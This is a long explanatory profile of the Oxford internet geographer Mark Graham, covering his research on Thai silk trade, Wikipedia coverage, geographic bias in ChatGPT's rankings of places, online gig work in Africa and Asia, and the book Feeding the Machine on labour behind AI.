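# Mark Graham: career, research and the Fairwork project

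## Who is Mark Graham, and how did a geographer come to study the internet?

Mark Graham is Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's centre for research into how people and institutions behave online. He is an economic geographer and studies who benefits and who loses out as digital systems spread further into the places where people live and work. He also directs Fairwork, a project he founded in 2018 that rates companies on how they treat digital workers. The most recent book listed on his University of Oxford page is *Feeding the Machine* (2024), which he wrote with James Muldoon and Callum Cant about the human labour behind artificial intelligence.

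Graham's doctoral research was about silk weaving in northeastern Thailand. He went there to find out who gets the money when the internet connects a poor producer to a rich buyer, and he has asked versions of that question ever since.

### What internet geography is

Internet geography is the study of where the internet's users, content, firms and workers are, and of how the internet changes relations between places. Geographers argued that cables, offices and people have to be somewhere, and that their locations affect who can use a network and on what terms. They were responding to the many writers in the 1990s who expected electronic networks to make location irrelevant. The economist Richard O'Brien, for example, subtitled his 1992 book on global finance "The End of Geography".

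A place also has a presence online, in the maps, search results and encyclopedia articles that describe it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mark Graham* page calls these the "virtual attributes and digital shadows" of people and places. A visitor may never find a café that is missing from the online map, even if it is well located. When Graham won a Philip Leverhulme Prize, a British award for researchers, he wrote in *Philip Leverhulme Award* (2016) that he would use the money to study which people and places these digital layers make more powerful and which they exclude.

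Graham set out the research questions the following year in *Job vacancy for a 'Digital Geographer' at the Oxford Internet Institute* (2017). He asked where people produce and consume digital knowledge, how Wikipedia and Google represent different places, how likely it is that local people wrote the content about a place, and whether these representations reproduce inequalities within cities. The new researcher would collect data from websites automatically, map it and analyse it statistically.

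The rest of his work concerns the economy and requires a few more terms. A production network is the set of linked firms, workers and places that make a product or service. For a silk scarf, it includes the household that reels the yarn, the weaver, the merchant in Bangkok, the foreign importer and the shop. Disintermediation is the removal of middlemen between producers and buyers, as when the weaver sells the scarf directly to the person who will wear it.

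Digital labour is paid work that people do online or that companies organise through digital platforms. Platform work is work that an app or website assigns, either in a particular place, such as deliveries and taxi rides, or online, where the worker and the client may live on different continents. Data work is the work people do to prepare, label or check data for AI systems, or to moderate online content. These categories overlap. A person who labels photographs through a website does both platform work and data work, while an employee of an outsourcing company who labels the same photographs in an office does only data work.

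Graham describes such workers in much the same way as the weaver. In his profile as a migration researcher at the University of Oxford, he writes that he has led three large multi-country studies of the production networks of digital work. He gives Kenyan data entry workers and Filipino personal assistants as examples of people that important digital networks depend on.

### Training in Kentucky

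Graham was born in Manchester in 1980 and took all his degrees in the United States. He first worked outside universities. His literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, lists on its *Mark Graham* page bar work in Manchester, a factory assembly line in Germany that made microchips and remote-controlled toys, and jobs as a janitor, dishwasher and car washer in Kentucky. He took a BSc in Geography (1999–2002) and an MSc in Geoscience (2002–2004) at Western Kentucky University in Bowling Green, then a PhD at the University of Kentucky in Lexington, awarded in 2008.

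Two geographers there, Matthew Zook and Thomas Leinbach, jointly directed his doctorate. Zook had already mapped where American firms produced commercial internet content, and Graham says this research in many ways led him to begin the PhD. The two soon published together on Google and the digital representation of places. Leinbach's suggestions shaped the design of the Thai project, and he visited some of the research sites in 2007. Graham received dissertation grants from the National Science Foundation and the Association of American Geographers, as well as several awards from the university.

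### The Thai silk study

The dissertation starts with the question of why the people who make silk are often poor when silk is a luxury. *New Silks Roads* (Graham, 2008) put the number of Thai households that relied on silk for extra income at between 150,000 and 500,000, most of them in the northeast. Rural women and older household members did most of the reeling and weaving by hand. Erik Cohen's earlier research on Thai crafts had found that profits rose with each step away from the maker and that foreign importers added the highest mark-ups.

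Many people in government and development agencies thought the internet could change this. They reasoned that a village weaver sells to a trader because she cannot reach a customer in London or Los Angeles. The trader sells to a merchant, who sells to an exporter, and each of them pushes down the price they pay and raises the price they charge. If the weaver can advertise on a website, some of these people become unnecessary, and she and the customer can share the money that used to go to them. Graham illustrated the idea with a series of diagrams, which begin with the full chain, then remove some of the intermediaries, and end with the producer and consumer dealing directly.

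The Thai government had also invested in this hope. Thaksin Shinawatra, who became prime minister in 2001, launched programmes to spread information technology through the country, and a large state-funded website, Thaitambon.com, marketed village crafts to the rest of the world. By the estimates available to Graham, only five to ten per cent of Thais had internet access.

Graham broke the problem into five questions. He asked where in the chain people used the internet, how it had changed the chain and the flow of money along it, and how this affected the living conditions of those involved. He also asked how popular claims about cutting out middlemen compared with what had happened, and whether older methods of making silk were giving way as producers dealt with distant customers.

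He analysed the text of websites that sold Thai silk to find out what sellers claimed. Some sellers told customers that they were buying directly from the source, or that a purchase would preserve a tradition or keep villagers from having to migrate to the city. He surveyed and interviewed producers and merchants to learn how the trade worked in practice, both online and face to face, with questionnaires in English and Thai. The 2007 interviews and surveys covered 173 sellers. He worked out what share of their sales went to final customers, to manufacturers and to other intermediaries, a figure that should change if disintermediation is happening. He also compared the websites' claims with data on prices and wages, and wrote case studies of particular places and projects, including Thaitambon.com.

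Graham found very few cases of disintermediation, in which the internet had cut out middlemen. Firms that used the internet were more likely to act as what he called cybermediaries, buying from intermediaries and selling to other intermediaries. They did reach customers in a wider range of countries, so the hope of larger markets was better fulfilled than the hope of shorter supply chains. But the new connections were mainly between people who already held privileged positions in the trade.

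This is good evidence against the hope that internet access alone would get rid of traders, but weaker evidence about what the internet caused. Graham studied the sellers at roughly one moment rather than over years, so a merchant with a website may have been a merchant long before going online. The study also dates from 2007, so it cannot show what happened once many more villagers were connected. Thailand had about two million internet users in 2000 and more than seventeen million by 2010.

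### What happened to the weaving

Graham returned to the fifth question, about tradition, in *Perish or Globalize* (2011), an article for the geography journal *ACME*. By then he was writing about "production networks" of silk, whereas his dissertation had mostly used the term "commodity chains". The article compares two predictions. The optimistic one is that weavers could use pictures and stories on a website to explain why hand-woven cloth costs more, and so find enough buyers to keep the craft going. The pessimistic one is that distant buyers would have more power than the weavers, who would change the cloth to suit them.

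The article finds some truth in both. Online sales helped weaving to continue, but the weaving itself was changing, partly because customers abroad did not necessarily value the patterns that informed Thai buyers valued. Buyers on another continent also need a description of the cloth, preferably a standard one, while a weaver's knowledge of it is largely tacit, learned through practice and never written down. Handmade Thai silk fits standard descriptions badly. It is coarse, and weavers produce it in small batches and struggle to repeat an exact colour and thickness across a large order. Machine-made silk has none of these problems and is cheaper.

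To test the argument, Graham used product descriptions to sort sellers by whether they offered only traditional patterns, only non-traditional fabrics or a mixture, and compared the sales of firms with and without websites. He acknowledged that without data over time he could not measure the internet's precise effect. His fieldwork also documents other pressures on the craft. Of the hundreds of weavers he met, only a handful were in their teens or twenties. Young women told him that factories paid about the same and offered air conditioning and the company of friends. Weavers could not count on officials either. When Graham asked the governor of Kalasin province how more money might reach the makers of praewah, a local silk, the governor replied that they already charged too much, and mentioned the expensive gifts of silk he had to take to meetings in Bangkok. Given these other pressures,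 the article is more convincing on how online trade can change a craft than on how much of the change in Thailand came from it.

### Posts at Oxford

Graham was at the Oxford Internet Institute by 2011, when the silk article appeared. An undated author's note on the *Books by Mark Graham* page of Wob, an online bookseller, lists him as Senior Research Fellow and Director of Research at the institute, evidently before he became a professor. He was later both an Associate Professor and a Senior Research Fellow, according to a speaker's biography from the Kapuscinski Lectures, a European series of talks on development. The biography was written in 2014 or later, since it mentions the Starting Grant that the European Research Council awarded him that year. The grant paid for a team to spend five years studying "knowledge economies" in fifteen African cities, from small online tasks to innovation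 hubs.

Oxford gave Graham the title of Professor of Internet Geography in September 2016 through its Recognition of Distinction exercise, which gives the title of professor to scholars already working at the university. The Oxford University Gazette (2016) published the results on 29 September.

He holds several other affiliations. The table below lists as current the ones that appear both on Oxford's site and on Green Templeton College's *Professor Mark Graham* page. Fairwork's *Mark Graham* page adds the Technische Universität Berlin, and openDemocracy's *Mark Graham* page, an old author biography, lists the fellowship at the London School of Economics.

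| Institution | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Green Templeton College, Oxford | Senior Research Fellow and member of the Governing Body | Present |
| School of Geography and the Environment, Oxford | Research Affiliate | Present |
| Centre for Information Technology and National Development in Africa, University of Cape Town | Research Associate | Present |
| Berlin Social Science Centre | Visiting Researcher | Present |
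| Institute for the Cooperative Digital Economy, The New School, New York | Faculty Affiliate | Present |
| Technische Universität Berlin | Visiting Researcher | Unclear: Fairwork lists it, Oxford does not |
| Alan Turing Institute, London | Faculty Fellow | Past: began by May 2017 |
| Department of Media and Communications, London School of Economics | Visiting Fellow | Past: dates unknown |

Graham's fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has probably ended, though old biographies that mention it are still online. He signed the job notice of 8 May 2017 as a Faculty Fellow, and he still held the fellowship in March 2018, according to HKW's *Mark Graham* (2018), a biography from the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt. Janklow & Nesbit UK list him as a fellow on a page that mentions his 2024 book, but Oxford, his college and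 Fairwork don't mention the fellowship. None of these organisations gives an end date.

### Advice to governments

Graham has also advised governments and international bodies. From 2014 to 2016 he sat on the Digital Advisory Panel of the Department for International Development, then the British ministry for overseas aid. He has been an appointed expert for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, in which governments and specialists work together on AI policy. In 2024 he was a coordinator of a G20 task force on new digital technologies, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and decent work.

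He has presented to the G20's working group on development, the International Telecommunication Union and a British Foreign Office roundtable on technology and geopolitics. According to the University of Oxford, major reports by the World Bank and by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, have drawn on his research. The university also says he has helped shape digital development strategies and labour policies in Europe, Africa and elsewhere, though it does not name a policy that changed on his advice.

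## What did he find about whose places and knowledge appear online?

Graham's research on online information starts from the idea that a place now consists partly of the information about it. He has compared places to palimpsests, manuscripts written over many times, with digital information as the newest layer. The people who write this information and the companies that rank it therefore affect where others go and what they expect to find. He uses the term "information geographies" for the uneven distribution of information about places and of the people who produce it.

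### Google Maps and DigiPlace

Graham was still a doctoral student when he and Matthew Zook, one of his supervisors, published two articles in 2007 about Google's new maps. They used the word "DigiPlace" for the mixture of ranked online data and physical places. Zook and Graham explained in *The creative reconstruction of the Internet* (2007) that software selects what appears in DigiPlace. Unlike buyers of the same paper map, two people may see different results, and the results can change from one day to the next.

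The selection depended on Google's ranking software. Its best-known part, PageRank, treated each link to a web page as a vote for it, and votes from important pages counted for more. Google Maps combined online popularity with distance, so a well-known business across town could appear above an obscure one around the corner. A business with no web presence beyond a phonebook entry risked not being seen.

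Zook and Graham illustrated this with searches in Lexington, Kentucky. When they searched for pizza in August 2005, local restaurants with many links from reviews and guides ranked highly. By June 2006 national chains had replaced all but one of the local restaurants, and searches in four other American cities showed the same pattern. Zook and Graham could not tell whether Google had changed its software or others had learned to manipulate it. Of the ten results for "abortion", eight were counselling services that discouraged abortion and two were medical facilities that provided it. Several of the counselling listings shared an address, so one organisation may have appeared more than once.

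Their main worry was that a private company had become the gatekeeper to this information. Google Earth users could pin notes to locations. The rules prohibited political material, but Google enforced them erratically. A note marking a torture site from the Pinochet years in Chile stayed up. Another user reported that Google had cancelled his account over a map of Tampa's power lines, after the electricity company complained. The pizza searches show how far a ranking could move in ten months without any public explanation, but a few searches and notes cannot show how often Google's decisions changed what people did in a city. The companion article, Zook and Graham's *Mapping DigiPlace* (2007), also studied Google Maps and argued that culture and code together influence how people perceive the places on the map.

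According to Wikipedia's *Matthew Zook*, the pair founded a blog called Floatingsheep in 2009 to study how online information about places relates to life offline. In *Mapping Cyberscapes*, a message to fellow internet researchers, Zook (2010) presented the blog as an informal way to share findings from their academic project. The early posts mapped what users had put online about subjects such as religious practice around the world and abortion services in the United States.

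### Who writes Wikipedia, and about where

Google kept its ranking rules largely secret. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it was a better place to find out whether wider internet access would let people in more places be heard. In *Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information*, Graham, Hogan and colleagues (2014) studied geotagged articles (those with coordinates attached) in 44 language editions, on subjects such as monuments, battlefields and towns.

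Europe and North America accounted for 84 per cent of these articles, the New Statesman (2014) reported from the study's figures. Antarctica had 14,959, more than any country in Africa. Japan had just over 94,000, more than the whole of the Middle East and North Africa, which had 88,342. Wikipedias in regional languages did not necessarily cover their own regions more than other places. The Arabic Wikipedia had 433 geotagged articles about Egypt and 2,428 about Italy, Quartz reported. All these counts date from the early 2010s.

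In the Oxford Internet Institute's *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?* (2014), Graham reported that population, broadband access and the number of edits from each country accounted for much of the difference in how many articles countries had. Most of the Middle East and North Africa had fewer articles than these factors predicted, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had far fewer, despite their wealth and good internet connections. About half the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had more than predicted, though some of them still had very few. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Information Imbalance* suggests that outsiders may have written many of these articles for the sake of completeness, without local knowledge.

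*Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (Graham, Straumann and Hogan, 2015) examined who edited the articles. Graham wrote in a blog post, *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on #Wikipedia*, that about 75 per cent of the edits to content about Europe, Oceania and North America came from within those regions. Edits to content about Asia were split almost evenly between people inside and outside the region. Sub-Saharan Africa had so few editors that outsiders would have written most of the content about it even if the local editors had concentrated on their own region, which many did not. Graham said in the University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors’* that people in poorer places were also drawn to write about places that already had plenty of coverage.

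More internet users did not always mean more local content. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The geography of Wikipedia edits* found that Africa produced far fewer edits than expected, even after allowing for the share of people online. Graham's explanation is that information attracts more information. Wikipedia bans original research and requires editors to cite sources, so it is hard to start an article about a town that no book or newspaper has covered. An existing article is easier to correct and extend, and gives people a reason to return. Countries such as Britain, Sweden, Germany and Japan therefore gained from each new group of editors, while others never had enough editors to start this process.

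This fits the figures, but country-level statistics cannot confirm it. Editing creates articles, so the number of local edits is partly a cause of the gap and partly another measure of it. There is stronger evidence that broadband alone was not enough.

Graham brought this research to a wider readership in *Society and the Internet*, a collection he edited with William Dutton, the Oxford Internet Institute's founding director. His own chapter, which the institute dates to 2014, covers "data shadows", the information that exists about places, and who produces it.

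In *Geographies of Digital Exclusion* (2022), Graham and the data scientist Martin Dittus argue that digital representations have carried over older patterns of exclusion and often made them worse. Before the internet, people in a few European and North American centres produced most maps and reference works because they had the presses, archives and specialist skills, so they could decide which places to describe and how. This history matters for Wikipedia, whose editors have to cite published sources, and for artificial intelligence, whose developers train models on text that is just as uneven.

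### The Silicon Gaze

Graham returned to the subject in *The silicon gaze*, written with Zook and Francisco Kerche, a colleague at the Oxford Internet Institute. The article, published in January 2026, examines how ChatGPT compares places. Its title adapts Laura Mulvey's idea of the "male gaze", by which films present women as men want to see them. Kerche, Zook and Graham argue that a language model similarly presents places from the standpoint of the people who built it and those who wrote the text it learned from.

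Between March and May 2025, the researchers sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. Each question offered two places, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and the researchers instructed the model to answer with only one name. The 311 comparisons covered subjects from food and business to whose people were smellier. The places were 197 countries and territories, American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

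The researchers asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed, because the model sometimes favoured whichever name came first. For the countries this took 38,612 questions per comparison. A country gained a point when the model chose it both times, lost one when the model chose it neither time, and scored zero for a split. The totals gave a ranking. The model gave the same answer to a repeated question 97 per cent of the time, but its choices were not always consistent with one another, as it could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The rankings therefore summarise many separate choices, and the model need not contain a ranking itself.

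Richer places generally did best. The United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia tended to rank high on questions about which places were better, smarter, happier or more innovative, while much of Africa and the Middle East ranked low. The pattern also appeared within countries. The model rated wealthier Brazilian states such as São Paulo as "smarter" than Amazonas and Maranhão in the north, where more of the population is black, mixed-race or indigenous. In all three cities, it favoured whiter or more affluent neighbourhoods when asked where people were more beautiful.

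About 16 per cent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These outcomes were most common for insulting questions about individuals, such as who was uglier or lazier, and least common for questions about whole societies, such as those on corruption and safety. Graham and his co-authors suspect that this pattern reflects the stage of training in which human reviewers steer a model away from offensive answers.

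### Five kinds of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort their results into five overlapping biases. Availability bias comes from how much text about a place developers can easily collect. France ranked first for bread and much of sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low, although African breads such as kisra get little coverage in English. Pattern bias comes from which words writers use together. A language model predicts likely next words, so if people often write "smart" near "Singapore", the model is more likely to connect them, whatever the schools there are like. Every high-income country was in the top group for "smarter", and Chad came last.

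Averaging bias arises when a model reduces many different accounts to one familiar summary. Iran ranked first for poetry, probably because Rumi and Hafez are famous abroad, even though Western coverage of Iran is mostly about politics and sanctions. Trope bias is the repetition of stereotypes too mild for safety training to catch. Costa Rica, whose slogan "pura vida" appears throughout travel writing, ranked first for "vibes", and North Korea ranked as the stingiest country. Proxy bias occurs when something countable stands in for something hard to measure. The United States and Israel scored highly for "entrepreneurial spirit", which the paper attributes to the many published figures on start-ups and venture capital. Street traders and other informal businesses rarely appear in such figures.

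These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Graham and his co-authors worked them out by comparing maps and rankings, and they call their discussion interpretive. They had no access to the training data and left statistical comparisons with other measures for later articles. They also use scarce information to explain opposite results, Western Sahara's last place for musicians and Iran's first place for poetry. To test the explanations properly, researchers would have to predict the rankings from the training text before looking at them, which is difficult with a closed model.

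### Can developers correct it?

Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, argue that this bias is intrinsic to generative AI and not an error that developers can simply correct. They reason that models learn from text, that rich countries have dominated the written record for centuries, and that more data or better fairness measures will not undo this history. This is the article's boldest claim, and it is too general for a study of one model over three months to prove.

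OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson said in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* that the company designs ChatGPT to avoid endorsing stereotypes, and that research with "forced-choice prompts and older models" does not reflect typical use or how current models behave. The statement included no test results from newer models.

The point about forced choices is partly right. ChatGPT normally declines to say which state has the laziest people, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, and the researchers designed their instruction to get round this. They also set the randomness of the answers close to zero, so a modest lean towards Germany would look almost the same as an overwhelming one. This fits poorly with their stated aim of imitating ordinary users. But the tilt also appeared, in a milder form, without a forced choice. When they asked the normal ChatGPT website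 for the best country in the world, it offered several criteria and a list of countries that were all rich and mostly Western.

Kerche and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that forced choices suppress nuance and may hide effects of debiasing that real users would see. They also note that rankings may shift as OpenAI updates its models, and that they asked only in English. They chose GPT-4o-mini after finding that its answers differed from GPT-4o's by 3 per cent, but they checked this with only one question, about which places were more LGBTQ+ friendly. They recommend repeating the audit over time, in more languages and with open-ended questions.

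Other studies fill some of these gaps. *Location Not Found* (2026) put open-ended questions to 32 models. On average, half the models' answers were American, compared with 26 per cent of the answers in the underlying data. The excess ranged from 42 percentage points for Grok 4 to roughly zero for Falcon 3. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) also let models answer freely and found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and culture, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. The language of the prompt seems to matter less than one might expect. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), English, Russian and Chinese prompts produced similar maps, with Western countries rated as more credible, although models penalised powerful countries of every kind in a task about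 breaches of international law.

The most direct challenge comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), in which five models compared 15 countries on six traits, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On subjective traits such as "vibes", models from Mistral, Qwen and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South, which in this study included Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. All five models shifted towards richer countries when the question came without context, as it did in Graham's audit, and away from them in the video scripts. The study shows that a preference for the West is not common to all language models, but it does not overturn the rankings from GPT-4o-mini because it tested no OpenAI model.

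A model that systematically favours the Global South is still biased, so this evidence is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that uneven text will always produce some kind of skew. The size and direction of the skew evidently depend on the model, and developers may be able to influence them. *The silicon gaze* recommends that companies report how well their data cover different places and pay to digitise neglected local archives, and that regulators support independent audits. It predicts that these measures would reduce the harm without removing its cause. Falcon 3's result suggests that the reduction could be large, but it concerns only the excess of American answers, not how the model treats other places.

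## Why did he turn to digital labour, and what do his books argue?

Until 2009, East Africa relied entirely on satellites for its internet connection. Undersea fibre-optic cables then reached the coast, and Graham asked whether better connections would bring good jobs. According to his Oxford Internet Institute profile, he studied how the internet affected the production networks of tea, tourism and outsourcing there, and who gained and who lost.

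Of these three industries, outsourcing was the one where internet access alone was most likely to get people in poor countries a better deal. A Thai weaver with a website still needed someone to ship the cloth, and Graham had found that most of the middlemen stayed. A typist in Nairobi, by contrast, can send finished work to London in seconds.

The European Research Council grant of 2014 let him pursue the question across Africa. The project, Geonet, had three areas of research. The grant paid Mohammad Amir Anwar to study digital labour full time, according to *The Digital Continent* (Anwar and Graham, 2022). Other team members studied technology entrepreneurs. *Digital Entrepreneurship in Africa* (2020), by Graham, Nicolas Friederici and Michel Wahome, argues that founders did well by adapting to local customers and poor infrastructure, and that the internet had not freed them from the older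 weaknesses of their local economies. *Digital Economies at Global Margins* (2019), a collection Graham edited, examines what digital connection has meant for people in the world's poorer places.

### The 2017 study

Several governments had already made plans for online work. Malaysia wanted 340,000 people from the poorest 40 per cent of earners to be working online by 2020, and Nigeria ran workshops that introduced thousands of people to the main platforms. In *Digital labour and development*, Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta (2017) examined how this work affected the people who did it.

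In 2014 and 2015, Graham and his Oxford colleagues Isis Hjorth and Vili Lehdonvirta interviewed 125 workers and 27 other people, such as policymakers and platform managers, in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. They also had the records of 61,447 projects completed on one large platform in March 2013. *The Risks and Rewards of Online Gig Work At the Global Margins*, a companion report by Graham, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, added a survey of 456 workers. The researchers could invite only people with public profiles, so they missed workers who had hidden theirs because they were fully booked.

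Some of the workers had done very well. Arvin, a former university lecturer in Manila, earned about $600 a month, almost three times his old salary. He worked 25 to 30 hours a week on search engine optimisation, writing and editing web pages to rank higher in searches. Tran, a software developer in Ho Chi Minh City, had earned at most $25,000 a year as an employee and made $40,000 as a freelancer. In the survey, 68 per cent of workers said the income was important or very important to their household.

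Others did well for a while. Kim-Ly left a bank job in Ho Chi Minh City for data entry work at $8 an hour, four times her salary. The client cut the rate to $6 and then ended the contract without warning. She accepted $4 from the next client and, a year later, still felt unable to ask for more. Tala, a virtual assistant in the Philippines, also started at $8, found few jobs, and lowered her rate to $4 and then $3.50.

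### Why pay falls although workers stay put

The main reason was that far more people wanted the work than could get it. The companion report gives the number of searchable profiles on one major platform on 7 April 2016, and how many of these people had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar there. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| Country | Searchable workers | Had found any paid work | Share |
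|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 221,100 | 32,800 | 15% |
| Vietnam | 7,700 | 1,000 | 13% |
| South Africa | 10,200 | 800 | 8% |
| Kenya | 21,700 | 1,500 | 7% |
| Malaysia | 11,900 | 500 | 4% |
| Nigeria | 7,000 | 200 | 3% |
| World | 1,775,500 | 198,900 | 11% |

In *Labour oversupply in the platform economy*, Graham (2017) wrote that people often asked him for these figures after talks. The figures probably exaggerate the surplus, since some people register without looking seriously for work and the count omits successful workers with hidden profiles. But the gap is so large that it would remain even after substantial correction. Malaysia's target of 340,000 online workers looks far off, since only 500 had found any work on this platform.

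A surplus of workers pushes pay down in any labour market. Distance usually limits the competition, because an employer in Nairobi mostly has to hire people who live nearby. But a client on a platform sees bids from Nairobi, Manila and Ho Chi Minh City side by side and can buy the same work wherever it is cheapest, which economists call labour arbitrage. Workers can see the other bids too, and Nu, a Vietnamese software tester, told the researchers that she checked what Filipinos were charging and set her own rate lower.

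The workers cannot move as easily as the work. They have homes, families and rent to pay in one place, and visa rules and the cost of migration keep most of them there. Ashon, a virtual assistant in Nairobi, had to move to a cheaper part of the city after a Canadian client changed the terms of his contract and he could not find enough other work. Workers also cannot easily act together against competitors they never meet. In the survey, 94 per cent belonged to no union or workers' association and 43 per cent felt easily replaceable. Graham said in *Gig economy platforms causing 'unpaid labour' among workers in developing world* (2019) that the same competition also pushes down wages and conditions in richer countries.

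In theory, a worker can also benefit from this market by selling a scarce skill to the highest-paying client anywhere in the world, as Arvin and Tran did. Platforms rank workers partly by clients' ratings and past jobs, so those who start well tend to be offered more work. Workers usually cannot take their ratings to another platform, which makes it harder to leave.

### Discrimination and the new middlemen

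Online work helped some people whom local employers would not or could not hire. Migrants in Malaysia and South Africa who lacked work permits could earn money online. So could Jean, a transcriber in the Philippines who had applied to outsourcing companies for seven years without an interview because she had no degree. But clients also discriminated. One advertisement told South Asians not to apply. A writer from a Nairobi slum let clients believe he lived in Australia because he thought he wouldn't get work otherwise.

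The platform's records partly supported these accounts. Clients undervalued newcomers from poorer countries, apparently because they expected worse work, but the gap narrowed once workers had good reviews. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The researchers found no clear sign that clients marked down workers from poorer countries regardless of their record, though they could not rule it out. Giving workers a way to prove their skills early would help against mistaken assumptions but not against outright hostility.

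The study also found new middlemen, as the silk research had. Workers with hundreds of good reviews won more jobs than they could do and passed the extra ones on. Maya, a student in Malaysia, bid $25 for a writing job that the client had listed at $50. A contractor with better ratings won it at $75, then offered it to her for $7.50, a tenth of the price. She took such jobs but thought them unfair. A middleman may earn part of the difference by dividing up a large project, choosing workers and taking responsibility for delivery. But the client chose this contractor largely for their reputation, and Maya could not build one of her own while someone else took the credit for her work.

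These cases show how the market can work against people, but not how often it does. Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta chose them to illustrate problems that policymakers had neglected, and said that they were not representative. Their article proposed four remedies: certification of fair employers, worker organising, regulation, and democratically controlled platforms. In *What Impact is the Gig Economy Having on Development and Worker Livelihoods?* (2017), Graham compared certification to the labels on ethically produced coffee and chocolate.

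### Three books on platform and outsourced work

*The Gig Economy* (2020), by Graham and the sociologist Jamie Woodcock, extends the argument to drivers, couriers and cleaners. They argue that, besides technology, the gig economy needed weak regulation, weak unions, customers used to ordering through apps, and workers who wanted or needed flexible hours. People made these conditions and can change them, and the book ends with remedies close to the four from 2017.

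Delivery riders in London can find one another and stop work together, because someone in another country cannot deliver a meal there. Online workers like transcribers have less of this power, so Graham has told them to look for "bottlenecks" where a protest could still disrupt business, such as a company's headquarters, its website or a town where many of its workers live.

*The Digital Continent* covers call centres, freelancing and data work in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. The book argues that African workers already help to make advanced technology, though few people associate the continent with it. In 2017 Anwar and Graham visited a centre that had started in old shipping containers in a rural town, ten hours' drive from the nearest international airport. About 300 people worked there in three shifts. They outlined everything in street photographs for self-driving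 cars, down to wires, leaves and, in one case, a bird on a pole. Each image took one to five hours, and the target was seven in an eight-hour shift, so workers could meet it only by working at close to the fastest pace.

Anwar and Graham asked one worker what the labelled images were for. The worker did not know, and said only that the client wanted a lot of them. They see this as an extreme case of alienation, in which workers have no connection to the product they make. The book also has a chapter on how gig workers cope with and resist the demands on them.

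*Digital Work in the Planetary Market* (2022), a collection that Graham edited with Fabian Ferrari, takes its title from his term for a labour market in which clients and workers anywhere can, in principle, deal with one another. Its contributors examine how digital work can depend on location in some respects but not others. Location still matters in the market Graham describes. Companies send work abroad because wages, laws and living costs differ between countries, and would have much less reason to do so otherwise.

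### *Feeding the Machine*

Graham's best-known book on the subject began with an audit. His project Fairwork tried out its standards on a Kenyan outsourcing company that advertised its services as ethical AI. He recalled in NU-Q Views' *Behind the Screen* that the company gave the team full access and that the team found workers in tears. Graham and two colleagues, James Muldoon and Callum Cant of the University of Essex, decided that an academic report would not be enough.

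*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by Muldoon, Graham and Cant, draws on hundreds of interviews and thousands of hours of fieldwork over more than a decade. Most chapters follow one person. Mercy, in Kenya, moderates content for Facebook's owner, Meta, through an outsourcing company. An extract in The Guardian (2024) describes her ten-hour shifts and her target of one post every 55 seconds, about 650 a day without breaks. One day she opened a video of a fatal car crash and saw that the victim was her grandfather. Workers who ran from their desks after seeing something terrible could lose productivity points if they didn't enter the right code first.

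The others do very different jobs. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, lists them in its review:

- Anita, who labels images in Uganda for slightly over a dollar an hour
- Li, a machine learning engineer in London
- Einar, a technician at a data centre in Iceland
- Laura, an Irish voice actor whose recordings a company used to train AI without her consent
- Alex, who works in an Amazon warehouse in Coventry
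- Tyler, a venture capital investor in Silicon Valley
- Paul, who organises moderators and data workers in Africa

The book calls the system that connects them an "extraction machine". A few companies own the data centres, chips and undersea cables that large AI models require, which gives them what the book calls infrastructural power. They take in labour, along with writing, art, electricity and water, and most of the profit goes to their shareholders. For data work they hire outsourcing companies, which compete for contracts on price and protect their margins with high targets, short contracts and low wages. Muldoon, Graham and Cant compare this to the way factory owners controlled labour in earlier industries.

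Secrecy helps keep the system going. Graham said in the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024) that people who buy coffee or shoes have some idea of the plantation or sweatshop behind them, but few can picture the workers behind a product that seems automatic. Suppliers often do not know what their work is for. He told NU-Q Views that non-disclosure agreements run through the whole supply chain, and that a labelling company may receive an order for ten million images without being told their purpose.

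Most reviewers accepted this account. Publishers Weekly called *Feeding the Machine* a "damning exposé", and Shelf Awareness (2024) said it proved its thesis "with convincing clarity". Ethics Unwrapped praised the detail and did not dispute any of the evidence, but suspected that many readers would find the book "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism".

A more specific problem is that the idea of extraction has to cover several different complaints. Anita's pay is too low, a company used Laura's voice without permission, and Li has little say over what an AI company does with their work. Higher wages would help Anita but not Laura, who needs control over her recordings. The book is most persuasive about the outsourced workers, whose bad conditions it can trace through contracts and targets to the companies at the top.

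Its remedies target the same companies. Graham expects little from governments in poorer countries acting alone. If Kenya makes labour more expensive, he argues, the work can go to India or, if India does the same, to the Philippines. Regulators where the customers live have more power, because few AI companies would give up the European market. In 2024 he had some hope for the European Union's planned supply chain directive, which was meant to hold companies responsible for human rights abuses by their suppliers. The EU has since weakened some of its rules for business, but in Verdict's *Workers powering the AI industry face terrible conditions* he still expected supply chains to become more transparent.

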